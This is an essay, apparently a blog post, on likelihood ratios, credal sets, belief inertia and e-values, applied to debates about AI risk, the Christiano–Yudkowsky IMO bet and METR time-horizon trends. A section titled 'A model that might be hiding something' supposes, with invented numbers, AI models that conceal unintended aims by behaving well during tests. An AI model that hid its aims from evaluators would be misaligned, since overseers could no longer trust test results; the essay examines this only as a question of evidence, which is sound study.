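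Mayo-Wilson and Saraf suggest that the law of likelihood may seem plausible only because it matches what would persuade everybody. This gives likelihoodists a reason to believe the law, but how strong that reason is for someone who won't give a probability of AI catastrophe depends on why they refuse. If they think there is a correct probability that nobody knows, they can be sure that the evidence has shifted the correct odds in the same direction as everyone else's. If they think no probability exists, it is less clear why they should care what people with priors would conclude.

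### Comparisons without numbers

Often we cannot put numbers on the likelihoods either. In 1610 Galileo saw four objects that stayed near Jupiter as it moved, and took this as evidence that they orbited it. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf point out that he could not estimate how probable his observations would have been if the objects did not orbit Jupiter, since he could not observe other universes and count how often such observations occurred. His observations were still more likely if the objects did orbit it. Similarly, interviewers who give job applicants a new programming task may agree that a qualified applicant is more likely to complete it than an unqualified one, without agreeing on how much more likely.

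For such cases, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf replace probabilities with rankings, such as "this result is at least as likely under H1 as under H2". They require the rankings to obey axioms that hold for ordinary probabilities. For example, if A is at least as likely as C, B is at least as likely as D, A and B can't both occur, and C and D can't both occur, then "A or B" must be at least as likely as "C or D". They then prove a version of the law of likelihood for simple hypotheses. Supposing that H1 or H2 is true, E makes everyone whose rankings obey the axioms more confident of H1 if and only if E is more likely under H1 than under H2.

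They also prove that the part of the law that compares strengths has no such version. Suppose, for example, that findings E and F both favour H1, and that we can rank the four likelihoods, from highest to lowest, as E under H1, F under H1, E under H2 and F under H2. The numbers could be 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which would give a likelihood ratio of 3 for E and 8 for F. But they could also be 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, which would give 3 for E and 1.6 for F. The ranking is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which finding favours H1 more strongly.

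People who argue about misalignment are often in Galileo's position. They may agree that a model is more likely to cheat on a test if its training tends to produce unintended aims, but have no idea whether it is twice as likely or twenty times. If a model does cheat, they can still say which hypothesis this favours. But if another finding favours the rival hypothesis, they may not be able to tell from the rankings alone which hypothesis the two findings favour together.

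### How far inertia spreads

Vallinder argues that Rinard's urn isn't a special case, at least for people who use credal sets for the reason the philosopher James Joyce gives. Joyce thinks that a precise credence often goes beyond the evidence, and that a credal set should therefore include every probability function compatible with what we know.

Consider an ordinary coin whose bias you do not know. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a large family of possible members by two numbers. One, γ, is the member's initial credence that the coin will land heads. The other, λ, measures how stubborn the member is, and works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses. After h heads in n tosses, the member's credence that the next toss will land heads is

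(γλ + h)/(λ + n)

Suppose two members both start at 0.9 and are updated on 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The member with λ = 10 moves to about 0.504, while the one with λ = 1,000,000 moves only to 0.8996. Both would get close to the truth with enough tosses, but after any number of tosses, the set still includes members whose λ is so large that they have hardly moved.

Joyce mentioned a possible remedy, though he did not endorse it. It would exclude members whose initial credence in heads is close to 0 or 1, and members who rule out a whole range of biases in advance. Vallinder proves that this would not work, because the range of credences would never become narrower than it was at the start. If initial credences are limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, then after any sequence of tosses, every value between 0.1 and 0.9 will still be some member's credence.

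Vallinder then argues that if you follow Joyce and have no evidence yet, nothing rules out any credence in any claim that could be either true or false. There are rules for setting your credence once you know an event's chance, but you cannot learn the chance just by watching outcomes, as the coin example shows. You might infer it from the coin's symmetrical shape, but you would first need to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. That requires physical theories, and your credence in those would also start out ranging from 0 to 1. You might trust an expert, but you would first need to know that they were one, and they would have faced the same difficulty. Vallinder concludes that your credence in a claim would always range from 0 to 1 unless your evidence logically settled it, though you could still make a few comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more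 probable than five. Vallinder considers this a decisive reason to reject Joyce's view.

This is awkward for anyone who declines to give a probability of AI catastrophe merely because the evidence does not require one. The evidence does not require an insurer to adopt a particular probability of a car accident either, unless the insurer assumes that next year's drivers will be much like last year's. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason for declining. They argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe, unlike insurers, lack a useful reference class. But anyone who relies on a reference class has excluded the members that give it no weight, and so has abandoned the rule that beliefs may never go beyond the evidence.

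### Replies to the problem of inertia

Joyce accepts inertia for the coin. He argues that you cannot learn from data unless you already have views about how data should change your mind, and that someone who knows nothing about the coin has no such views. His argument is plausible for the coin but much less so for Rinard's urn, where you know exactly how a green marble should change your odds.

Bradley agrees with Joyce about complete ignorance. A fully vacuous set for the coin includes credence functions that make tails almost certain on the next toss after one lands heads. If you take these functions seriously, you should not expect to learn, and Bradley calls this inertia "not a bug, it's a feature". But people are rarely so ignorant. If you know that you are watching repeated tosses of one coin, you can exclude these functions and set a maximum for λ. With a maximum of 10, the range for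 heads still runs from 0 to 1 before the first toss, but after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it runs only from 0.495 to 0.505. Someone can therefore start with no opinion about heads and still learn. Each person chooses their own maximum, and Bradley thinks the choice should depend on how willing they are to risk jumping to conclusions.

This works well for coins, but Bradley says in a handout, *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, that many problems of inference don't have the structure it needs. Rinard's urn is one example. None of the priors in the set is stubborn, since each multiplies its odds by ten at every green marble, but some start with arbitrarily low odds, and only a limit on the prior odds would prevent that. Hypotheses about AI that give definite likelihoods are like the urn in this respect.

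Moss argues that the rule against inertia applies to a credal set as a whole, so it is a mistake to look for the members that break it. In the same way, we can ask a group of people to lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. Philosophers already hold that a rational person should be open to changing their mind, and usually do not derive this from anything more basic. A credal set that no evidence could shift breaks the same rule, even if none of its members is irrational. Bradley objects that in the case of the coin, the rule amounts to a maximum for λ, which we can check member by member. A more serious difficulty is that many different credal sets would satisfy Moss's rule, and we cannot use it to choose between them. Someone with a vacuous credal set about AI would learn that they ought to be more opinionated, but not in what way.

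Peden replaces credal sets with the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, in which probabilities come from known frequencies. Suppose you are about to draw a card from a tarot deck and know nothing about its contents. Your probability of drawing a Fool is the whole interval from 0 to 1. If a reliable friend then tells you that 90% of the cards are Fools, your probability becomes 0.9, even if you know nothing about how you will pick the card. Under Kyburg's rules, you use the more precise statistic unless a more relevant one conflicts with it. On this theory, you escape inertia as soon as you can infer any informative frequency from your evidence.

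However, Kyburg's probabilities do not always change as Bayes' theorem requires, and Peden admits that this makes them unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions. They would also be of little use for predicting AI catastrophe, because without a useful reference class the interval would stay at 0 to 1. They might be more useful for narrower claims, such as how often a given model cheats on a given kind of test, because researchers can count cases.

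Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) warns that a system starting from the set of all possible priors could not learn from any finite amount of data, and builds credal sets from finitely many priors instead. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) keeps the members of the set but adds a second layer of confidence about which of them better model the process that produces the data. Vallinder also thinks weighting the members is promising. The range could then stay the same while the weight shifted towards the members that the evidence supports.

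### Discarding members that predicted badly

A simpler proposal is to discard members that predicted the evidence badly. In the version Bradley describes, you look at the probability each member gave the evidence beforehand, keep the members whose probability is at least some fraction of the highest, and update only those.

In the earlier example, the likelihoods were 0.9 and 0.1. A member with a prior of p for H1 gave the evidence a probability of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. The highest such probability is 0.9, from members who were practically certain of H1. If the cut is at half of that, a member must have given the evidence a probability of at least 0.45 to stay, so every prior below 0.4375 is removed. A prior of exactly 0.4375 becomes 0.875 after updating. A single observation therefore takes the person from no opinion at all to a credence of at least 0.875.

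But this lower limit depends heavily on where we put the cut. With the cut at a fifth of the best value, the posterior ranges from 0.5 upwards. At nine tenths, it ranges from about 0.986 upwards. Below one ninth, no members are discarded and the range is still 0 to 1. The evidence doesn't determine which cut to use. Vallinder similarly objects that discarding members below a fixed threshold goes beyond the evidence, which credal sets were supposed to avoid.

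It is also unclear why a poor prediction should discredit a prior. In the earlier example, 1 person in 10,000 has a skin disease, and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 19. A doctor who has no idea how common the disease is might start with a vacuous credal set. If she discards every prior that gave the test result less than half the probability that the best prior gave it, one positive test removes all priors below about 0.47, including the true one. She concludes that the patient is at least 94% likely to be ill, when the right figure is about 0.2%. The true prior gave a positive result a low probability because positive results are in fact improbable.

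The order in which you learn things can matter too. Bradley shows that discarding members after each piece of evidence can give a different result from applying the cut once to all of it. Suppose one finding favours H1 by 0.9 to 0.1, and another, independent finding favours H2 by the same amount. If you consider them together, they cancel out, so you discard no members and the range is still 0 to 1. If you apply the half cut to the first finding and then to the second, the range becomes 0.4375 to 1. In the opposite order, it becomes 0 to 0.5625. Two people who read the same two reports about AI could therefore disagree just because they read them in a different order.

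Bradley also shows that following this rule can guarantee a loss of money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a ticket is drawn from lottery A (heads), which is fair, or lottery B (tails), about which you know nothing. Each has 100 tickets. Before the toss, you would pay about 50p for a bet that pays £1 on heads. Then you hear the winning number, say 37. The half cut keeps only members who had thought lottery B very likely to produce 37. They are all now at least 98% confident that the ticket came from lottery B, so you would pay about 98p for a bet that pays £1 on tails. The same would have happened with any other number, so you were bound to spend about £1.48 to collect £1. A cut below a hundredth of the best value would avoid the loss, but it would remove no members in the example with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1.

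The rule seems to use the evidence twice, once to choose the members and again to update them. This would not be a mistake if the person had weighted the members beforehand. Bayes' theorem would then require them to give more weight to members that had predicted well and also to update each member's credence in H1, and the two steps together would count the evidence only once. For example, if someone gives equal weight to every prior between 0 and 1, and the likelihoods are again 0.9 and 0.1, their overall credence in H1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, as it would from a single prior of 0.5. But a person who can weight the members already has a credence in H1. Without the weights, the second use of the evidence has no such justification.

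## Broad hypotheses and the weights inside them

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each hypothesis gives the evidence a definite probability, but "AI progress will be fast" does not, because it covers many speeds. Someone who takes "fast" to mean ten times the old pace might have to count METR's finding of a doubling in favour of the rival trend, since a doubling is closer to no change than to a tenfold speed-up.

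A simple hypothesis gives a definite probability to every possible observation. A composite hypothesis covers several simple ones, and its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs:

P(E|H) = P(E|V1) × P(V1|H) + P(E|V2) × P(V2|H) + ...

Here V1, V2 and so on are the versions of H. The weight P(V1|H) is how probable the first version is if H is true, before anyone has seen the evidence. This is a prior probability, though not the one people usually mean when they refuse to give priors. Even if you decline to say how probable fast progress is, you still need to say how probable a tenfold speed-up is if progress is fast. The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the prior odds from the likelihood ratio, but it leaves these weights inside the ratio.

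The blog post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, which discusses disputes about AI risk, says that readers can work entirely with likelihood ratios and leave priors aside, which is right for simple hypotheses. The post also asks readers to understand each hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it is true and work out what else would follow. A broad hypothesis about AI could be true in many different worlds, and it is easy to overlook that you have to decide how much weight to give each one.

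According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict likelihoodists keep to simple hypotheses because they consider the weights too subjective to belong in a measure of evidence. Mayo objects in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* that this confines the law to rather artificial cases. The restriction would also exclude most claims about AI.

### Sober's unknown father

Sober illustrates the problem with the example of inferring a mother's genotype from her child's. The child's genotype also depends on the father, and we know nothing about him. Statisticians call his genotype a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the likelihoods but isn't what we want to infer.

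Suppose a gene has two variants, A and a, and the child has one of each. If the mother is Aa, the probability of an Aa child is 1/2, whoever the father is. If she is AA, she always passes on A, so the child is Aa only if the father passes on a, which has probability 0 if he is AA, 1/2 if he is Aa and 1 if he is aa. "The mother is AA" therefore has no single likelihood until we average over the possible fathers.

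In a population where 64% of men are AA, 32% are Aa and 4% are aa, the average is 0.64 × 0 + 0.32 × 1/2 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2. The child's genotype then favours an Aa mother over an AA mother by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If we swap the 64% and the 4%, the average becomes 0.8, and the same genotype favours an AA mother by a factor of 1.6, even though the laws of inheritance are the same in both populations.

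These weights have the empirical backing that Sober asks of a prior, because geneticists can survey the men. They would also need to know whether women with different genotypes tend to choose different partners, since each weight is the probability of a kind of father given the mother's genotype. The weights inside a broad hypothesis about AI risk lack this backing, because nobody can survey the ways AI training might go wrong.

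### A model that might be hiding something

In this example, which uses invented numbers, testers give an AI model a task that tempts it to misbehave. The misalignment-prone hypothesis has two versions. On the open version, systems with unintended aims show them, and the model misbehaves with probability 0.6. On the concealing version, such systems behave well during tests, and the probability is 0.05. Under the intended-aims hypothesis, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.2, because even a well-trained model sometimes misunderstands a task.

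If w is the weight of the open version, the likelihood ratio of misbehaviour for the misalignment-prone hypothesis against its rival is

[0.6w + 0.05(1 − w)] / 0.2 = 0.25 + 2.75w

This ranges from 0.25, when all the weight is on concealment, to 3, when none is. It equals 1 when w = 3/11, or about 27%.

| Weight of the open version | Ratio if the model misbehaves | Ratio if it behaves well |
|---|---|---|
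| 0 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 3/11 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

If someone strongly expects concealment and gives the open version a weight of 0.1, then, counterintuitively, misbehaviour is evidence *against* the misalignment-prone hypothesis, because they expected misaligned models to hide it. Good behaviour is then weak evidence for the hypothesis. Nobody can consistently count both results as evidence of misalignment, because if one result is more probable on a hypothesis than on its rival, the other must be less probable.

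The weights matter less as misbehaviour accumulates. Suppose w is 3/11 and two tests are independent within each version. Either failure alone has a ratio of 1, but the two together have a ratio of 2.5, because the first failure raises the weight of the open version from 3/11 to 9/11. Two failures favour the misalignment-prone hypothesis at any w above about 0.105, and five in a row favour it at any w above about 0.004.

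At w = 0.5, one clean test favours the intended-aims hypothesis, but four clean tests slightly favour its rival, by a factor of 1.03. By then the open version adds almost nothing to the rival's likelihood, but the concealing version makes clean tests more likely than the intended-aims hypothesis does, with its failure rate of one in five. Defenders of the intended-aims hypothesis would presumably answer that well-trained models fail less often than that. They may be right, but then their hypothesis also combines several versions, and those need weights too.

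### Averages and best fits

The most direct remedy is to choose weights and publish them. "Present training tends to produce misaligned systems, half of which conceal it" gives misbehaviour a definite probability of 0.325, and anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the average. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), a review of the field, calls such an average an integrated likelihood, and describes nuisance parameters as a serious objection to theories that rely on likelihood alone. Royall worried that the choice of weights can be arbitrary, and publishing an arbitrary choice makes it easier to criticise but doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it.

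Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, argues from two axioms that we can do without weights by judging each hypothesis by its best-fitting version. The first axiom is that evidence favours H1 over H2 if every version of H1 fits better than every version of H2. The second is that if evidence favours some narrower hypothesis over H2, it also favours over H2 any broader hypothesis that the narrower one implies. It follows that evidence favours H1 over H2 whenever the best version of H1 fits better than the best version of H2. Zhang also measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two best versions' likelihoods, though this doesn't follow from the axioms.

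The proposal works well in Royall's trial, where the new treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients. Researchers wanted to know whether it succeeds more than 20% of the time, but the law of likelihood only covers comparisons between exact rates. Under Zhang's rule, the evidence favors "more than 20%" over "20% or less" by a factor of 91, the likelihood ratio for a success rate of 9/17 against a rate of 20%. The rule also ensures that evidence never favors part of a broad hypothesis over the whole, which seems reasonable.

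In the AI example the rule gives a much worse answer. If the model misbehaves, the open version fits best, and the misalignment-prone hypothesis is favored by a factor of 3. If the model behaves well, the concealing version fits best, and the misalignment-prone hypothesis is still favored, by a factor of 1.19. Since the same hypothesis is favored either way, there was no point in running the test. The medical trial doesn't have this problem because all the versions of "more than 20%" lie on the same side of the rival, so a low enough success rate would have counted against them, whereas the misalignment-prone hypothesis has versions on both sides. The problem comes from Zhang's second axiom, under which a broad hypothesis is scored by its best-fitting version and the versions that fit badly don't count against it.

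Sober objects that taking the best-fitting version answers a different question. We asked how well the evidence fits the claim that training tends to produce misaligned systems. The rule measures how well the evidence fits one narrow version of that claim, which we picked after seeing the result, much as someone might draw a card and then propose that the deck contains only copies of it.

Best-fit ratios are also hard to combine, as *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) points out. Suppose one laboratory sees the model misbehave and another sees it behave well. Multiplying the two best-fit ratios gives 3 × 1.19, or about 3.6. But the first ratio is based on misaligned models being open, and the second on their concealing. If a single version has to explain both results, the best ratio is only 1.5. A best-fit ratio still has one use as an upper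 limit, since no choice of weights could make a single failure favour the misalignment-prone hypothesis by more than a factor of 3.

### Betting against every version of the rival

Statisticians have recently developed a tool, the e-value, that limits how often we go wrong, whichever version of the rival is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) explains an e-value as the payout on a $1 bet against a hypothesis, called the null. The payout depends on the evidence and can be any amount from zero upwards, provided that the expected payout is at most $1 under every version of the null. A large payout is then evidence against the null. If the null is true, the chance of receiving $k or more is at most 1/k, since otherwise the expected payout would exceed $1. When the null is simple, this is the same limit on misleading evidence that Royall relied on. *Hypothesis Testing with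 E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes e-values as likelihood ratios generalised to composite hypotheses.

Suppose the intended-aims hypothesis is now only that the model misbehaves in at most 20% of tests. A ticket pays $3 if the model misbehaves and 50 cents if it doesn't. These payouts are the likelihood ratios of the open version against a rate of exactly 20%. If the true rate is r, the expected payout is 0.5 + 2.5r dollars, which is at most $1 for every r up to 20%. The ticket is therefore a fair test of every version of the null, without any need to weight them.

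You can also put your winnings into a ticket on the next test, and decide after each result whether to continue. Six failures in ten tests would turn $1 into 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about $46. If the null were true, you would have at most about a 2% chance of ever holding that much. This makes e-values attractive when people keep testing for as long as the results look interesting. Engineers are starting to use them for safety claims. For example, *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies them to automatic control systems.

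But the ticket is a bet on the open version. If misaligned models conceal their aims, it pays 50 cents in 19 tests out of 20, and you will soon lose nearly everything, even though the misalignment-prone hypothesis is true. A low payout therefore doesn't show that the null is right. To cover both versions, you would have to split your stake between them, which means giving them weights. *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) handles composite alternatives this way, by choosing a prior over their versions. Any prior keeps the error guarantee, but a badly chosen one can leave you with very little evidence. According to *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025), a well-designed e-value should grow rapidly if the alternative is true and the prior on it is correctly specified.

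For people who would rather not choose a prior, Grünwald and colleagues suggest picking the bet whose winnings grow fastest in the worst case. That doesn't help if the null is a rate of exactly 20%, because the safest bet is then to keep your dollar, and you learn nothing from the test. Any bet that makes money in the long run on the open version loses money on the concealing one, since a 3/11 mixture of the two gives the same probabilities for a single test as the null does.

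Bon and Robert (2024) note in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* that the method reverses the usual choice of priors, because you choose weights for the alternative and these determine the weights for the null. In the example, if you bet on the open version, you have to compare it with a rate of 20%, the nearest version of the null, even if you think a well-trained model would fail far less often. This protects against every version of the null, but it also means that an e-value can be much smaller than the likelihood ratio you would calculate from your own weights.

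### "Something else"

The broadest hypotheses are catch-alls, and Fitelson's weak law requires their likelihoods. "Present training methods are not misalignment-prone," for example, covers the intended-aims hypothesis, the possibility that training gives systems no stable aims, and possibilities nobody has thought of.

Barnard argued about this with the Bayesian statisticians L. J. Savage and Dennis Lindley in a discussion published in 1962. Mayo's *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces part of it. Savage held that you can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered, "We do not know." Savage agreed that such probabilities are likely to be vague, but thought the method workable if you can honestly believe that "something else" is rather improbable.

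Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes that there is one, though for all Savage knew, californium might turn straight to gas or soften like glass. A chemist can still work out which melting points are probable *if* there is one, without considering the alternatives. Lindley likewise said that a posterior probability holds only if nothing new turns up. Barnard replied that you then can't compare probabilities that depend on different lists of hypotheses. He said you might use likelihood to lay 2 to 1 on H1 against H2, but not to set odds on H1 against "the rest of the universe".

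Savage's condition is hard to meet for AI. *Bayesian updating in real life* describes an increasingly common view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, built detailed models of advanced AI that recent language models have not confirmed, and that better theories have since appeared. If so, those theories were part of the catch-all, "something else", when Yudkowsky was writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that new hypotheses are "peeled off" the catch-all in this way, and that the catch-all should matter less as this continues. That is much less reassuring for AI than for a mature science, because the systems under study change every few months.

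The invented example shows how the weights inside a broad hypothesis can change which hypothesis the evidence favours. If the open and concealing versions get equal weight, the misalignment-prone hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.325. We also assume that a model with no stable aims would misbehave half the time because it imitates whatever the test suggests. Misbehaviour still favours the misalignment-prone hypothesis over the intended-aims hypothesis by a factor of 1.63. But if "no stable aims" makes up more than 5/12 of the catch-all hypothesis, "not misalignment-prone", then misbehaviour favours the catch-all over "misalignment-prone".

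Zhang's rule can compare a hypothesis with its negation only inside a statistical model that limits what the negation includes. Without such a limit, the negation includes Barnard's hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, so no other hypothesis can have a higher one.

Naming a definite rival avoids all this. We can compare the misalignment-prone hypothesis with the intended-aims hypothesis and set aside "no stable aims". The conclusion is then narrower, because misbehaviour that favours misalignment over intended aims may show only that the intended-aims hypothesis is a poor one. *Inductive Logic* points out that, given prior odds, a pairwise comparison can still put an upper limit on a hypothesis's probability. If the evidence leaves one hypothesis a thousand times less probable than its rival, its probability is below 1 in 1,000, whatever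 other possibilities there are. The comparison puts no similar lower limit on the rival's probability, so comparisons of this kind are better at ruling hypotheses out than at confirming them.

### When the weights cannot change the direction

A person with no opinion about the weights can still report how the result depends on them. In the invented example, they can say that misbehaviour favours the misalignment-prone hypothesis if the open version has a weight above 3/11, and the intended-aims hypothesis if the weight is lower. This identifies what people disagree about, though it doesn't settle the dispute. They also don't need to agree on an exact weight. Someone who is sure only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.9 gets a ratio between 1.35 and 2.7, so they can conclude that misbehaviour favours the misalignment-prone hypothesis.

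If someone's credal set allows every possible weight, an ambiguous result creates a worse problem than belief inertia. The result favours different hypotheses under different members of the set, whereas in Rinard's urn each green marble favoured the same hypothesis under every member. This person therefore cannot even say that misbehaviour is evidence of misalignment.

The evidence favors the same hypothesis under every weighting if each version of that hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than each version of the other does. An average lies between its lowest and highest members, so no choice of weights can then reverse the comparison. This is Zhang's first axiom, and Royall accepted it too. Royall noted that in all other cases the evidence may raise or lower the odds between the hypotheses, depending on the prior. The invented example is one of these cases because 0.2 lies between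 0.05 and 0.6.

Testers can sometimes reduce this problem. Suppose they designed a test that models found hard to recognise as a test, so that even concealing models misbehaved 25% of the time, while the other probabilities stayed the same. The ratio for misbehaviour would then lie between 1.25 and 3 at every weight, and the ratio for good behaviour between 0.5 and 0.94. A person could tell which hypothesis either result favoured without assigning weights, though not how strongly. They could no longer tell if the disguised test was so confusing that well-meaning models failed it more than 25% of the time.

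## Evidence for faster AI progress

Hypotheses about AI are easiest to compare when people make definite forecasts before the result is known. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano published both forecasts in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

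### What one gold medal shows

Yudkowsky's forecast of a "16% or more" chance that an AI would win a gold medal covers a range of probabilities, so it has no definite likelihood. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would have earned him more credit if an AI won gold and lost him more if none did. Christiano eventually treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's forecast. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano's. Christiano had calculated these stakes in advance in bits, where each bit doubles the ratio. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

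A ratio of 2 is as strong as the evidence from drawing a single white ball from Royall's urn. Suppose the two men made a series of independent bets like this one, at 8% against 16%, and 16% was always the correct figure. It would take roughly 60 bets on average for the ratio to reach Royall's benchmark of 8, because most of the events would not happen, and each one that didn't would shift the ratio slightly back in Christiano's favor.

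The ratio of 2 compares the two men's forecasts rather than their general views of AI. One commenter thought it far too strong to give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, since neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that people want to know whose model of AI is right, but the bet only tested what each man had concluded after a few hours' thought. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's general view had a three in four chance of leading to a forecast of 16% and otherwise led to 8%, and that Christiano's had the reverse chances. The two views would then give gold probabilities of 14% and 10%, a ratio of only 1.4.

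Christiano also said beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about whether AI trends can be extrapolated, because machine theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Testing extrapolation requires something that researchers have measured repeatedly.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

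A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. A model with that horizon may also reliably solve some two-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

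In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour and reported that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, says METR's original report also noted a possible doubling time of three to five months, though based on only six data points. People still disagreed about which trend to extrapolate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

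Starting from one hour in March 2025, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 7 hours by November 2026, while one that doubles every four months would reach 32 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

### From two trends to a ratio

Twenty-seven hours is closer to 32 than to 7, but how strongly it favours the faster trend depends on how much horizons usually differ from a trend. Suppose the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation, σ) is one doubling, the measured horizon will be within a factor of two of the trend about two thirds of the time.

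Going from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. The seven-month trend predicts 2.86, so it misses by 1.90. The four-month trend predicts 5 and misses by 0.25. Under a bell curve, a miss of d has a likelihood proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so the ratio in favour of the faster trend is

exp[(1.90² − 0.25²) / 2σ²] = exp(1.77/σ²)

| Typical error, in doublings | Likelihood ratio for the 4-month trend |
|---|---|
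| 0.5 | about 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 37 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 |

The same observation is overwhelming evidence in the top row and very weak evidence in the bottom row. Two people who accept the 27-hour figure and both trends can still disagree by a factor of several hundred about how strong the evidence is.

The largest ratio, 1,200, also depends on assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve. If σ is half a doubling, the slower trend's forecast is off by nearly four standard deviations, and errors that large are extremely rare under a bell curve. In practice, they happen more often. If we keep the same scale but use Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely, the ratio falls to about 29.

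METR's published intervals let us roughly estimate the size of the error. In the January revision of its estimates (METR 2026), the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.44 doublings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. If errors of these sizes affect the start and end of our comparison independently, they combine to about one doubling, and the ratio is about 6.

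This could be too large or too small. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide partly because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do, and the tasks it has since added should narrow later intervals. On the other hand, the intervals cover only measurement error. They don't account for companies releasing models in jumps, which means the best public model may be ahead of the trend one month and behind it the next.

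Forecasters' own uncertainty is another guide. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. That spread corresponds to an error of about 0.84 doublings, which would make the ratio 12. By March, after METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. Yet November's 27 hours is close to the original 24, which suggests that a single noisy measurement can easily change people's forecasts.

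Taking these estimates together, I would not put much weight on any ratio above about 40. A ratio of 6 to 12 seems more reasonable, and is around Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence.

### A changing set of tasks

The comparison assumes that an hour on METR's scale meant the same in March 2025 and November 2026, although METR changed its tasks twice in between. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 56 minutes to 60, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

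For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. If the new tasks doubled the measured horizon, the comparable figure would be 13.5 hours. With an error of one doubling, that would favour the seven-month trend by a factor of about 1.5. A figure of about 15 hours would favour neither trend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another is possible, and would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the models face the same tasks, an error in the human times shifts all their horizons together and doesn't change the trend, unless the error is larger for some tasks than for others. That could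 happen if, for example, METR hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

Choices in the analysis have a smaller but not negligible effect. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the analysis. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and older models' by less.

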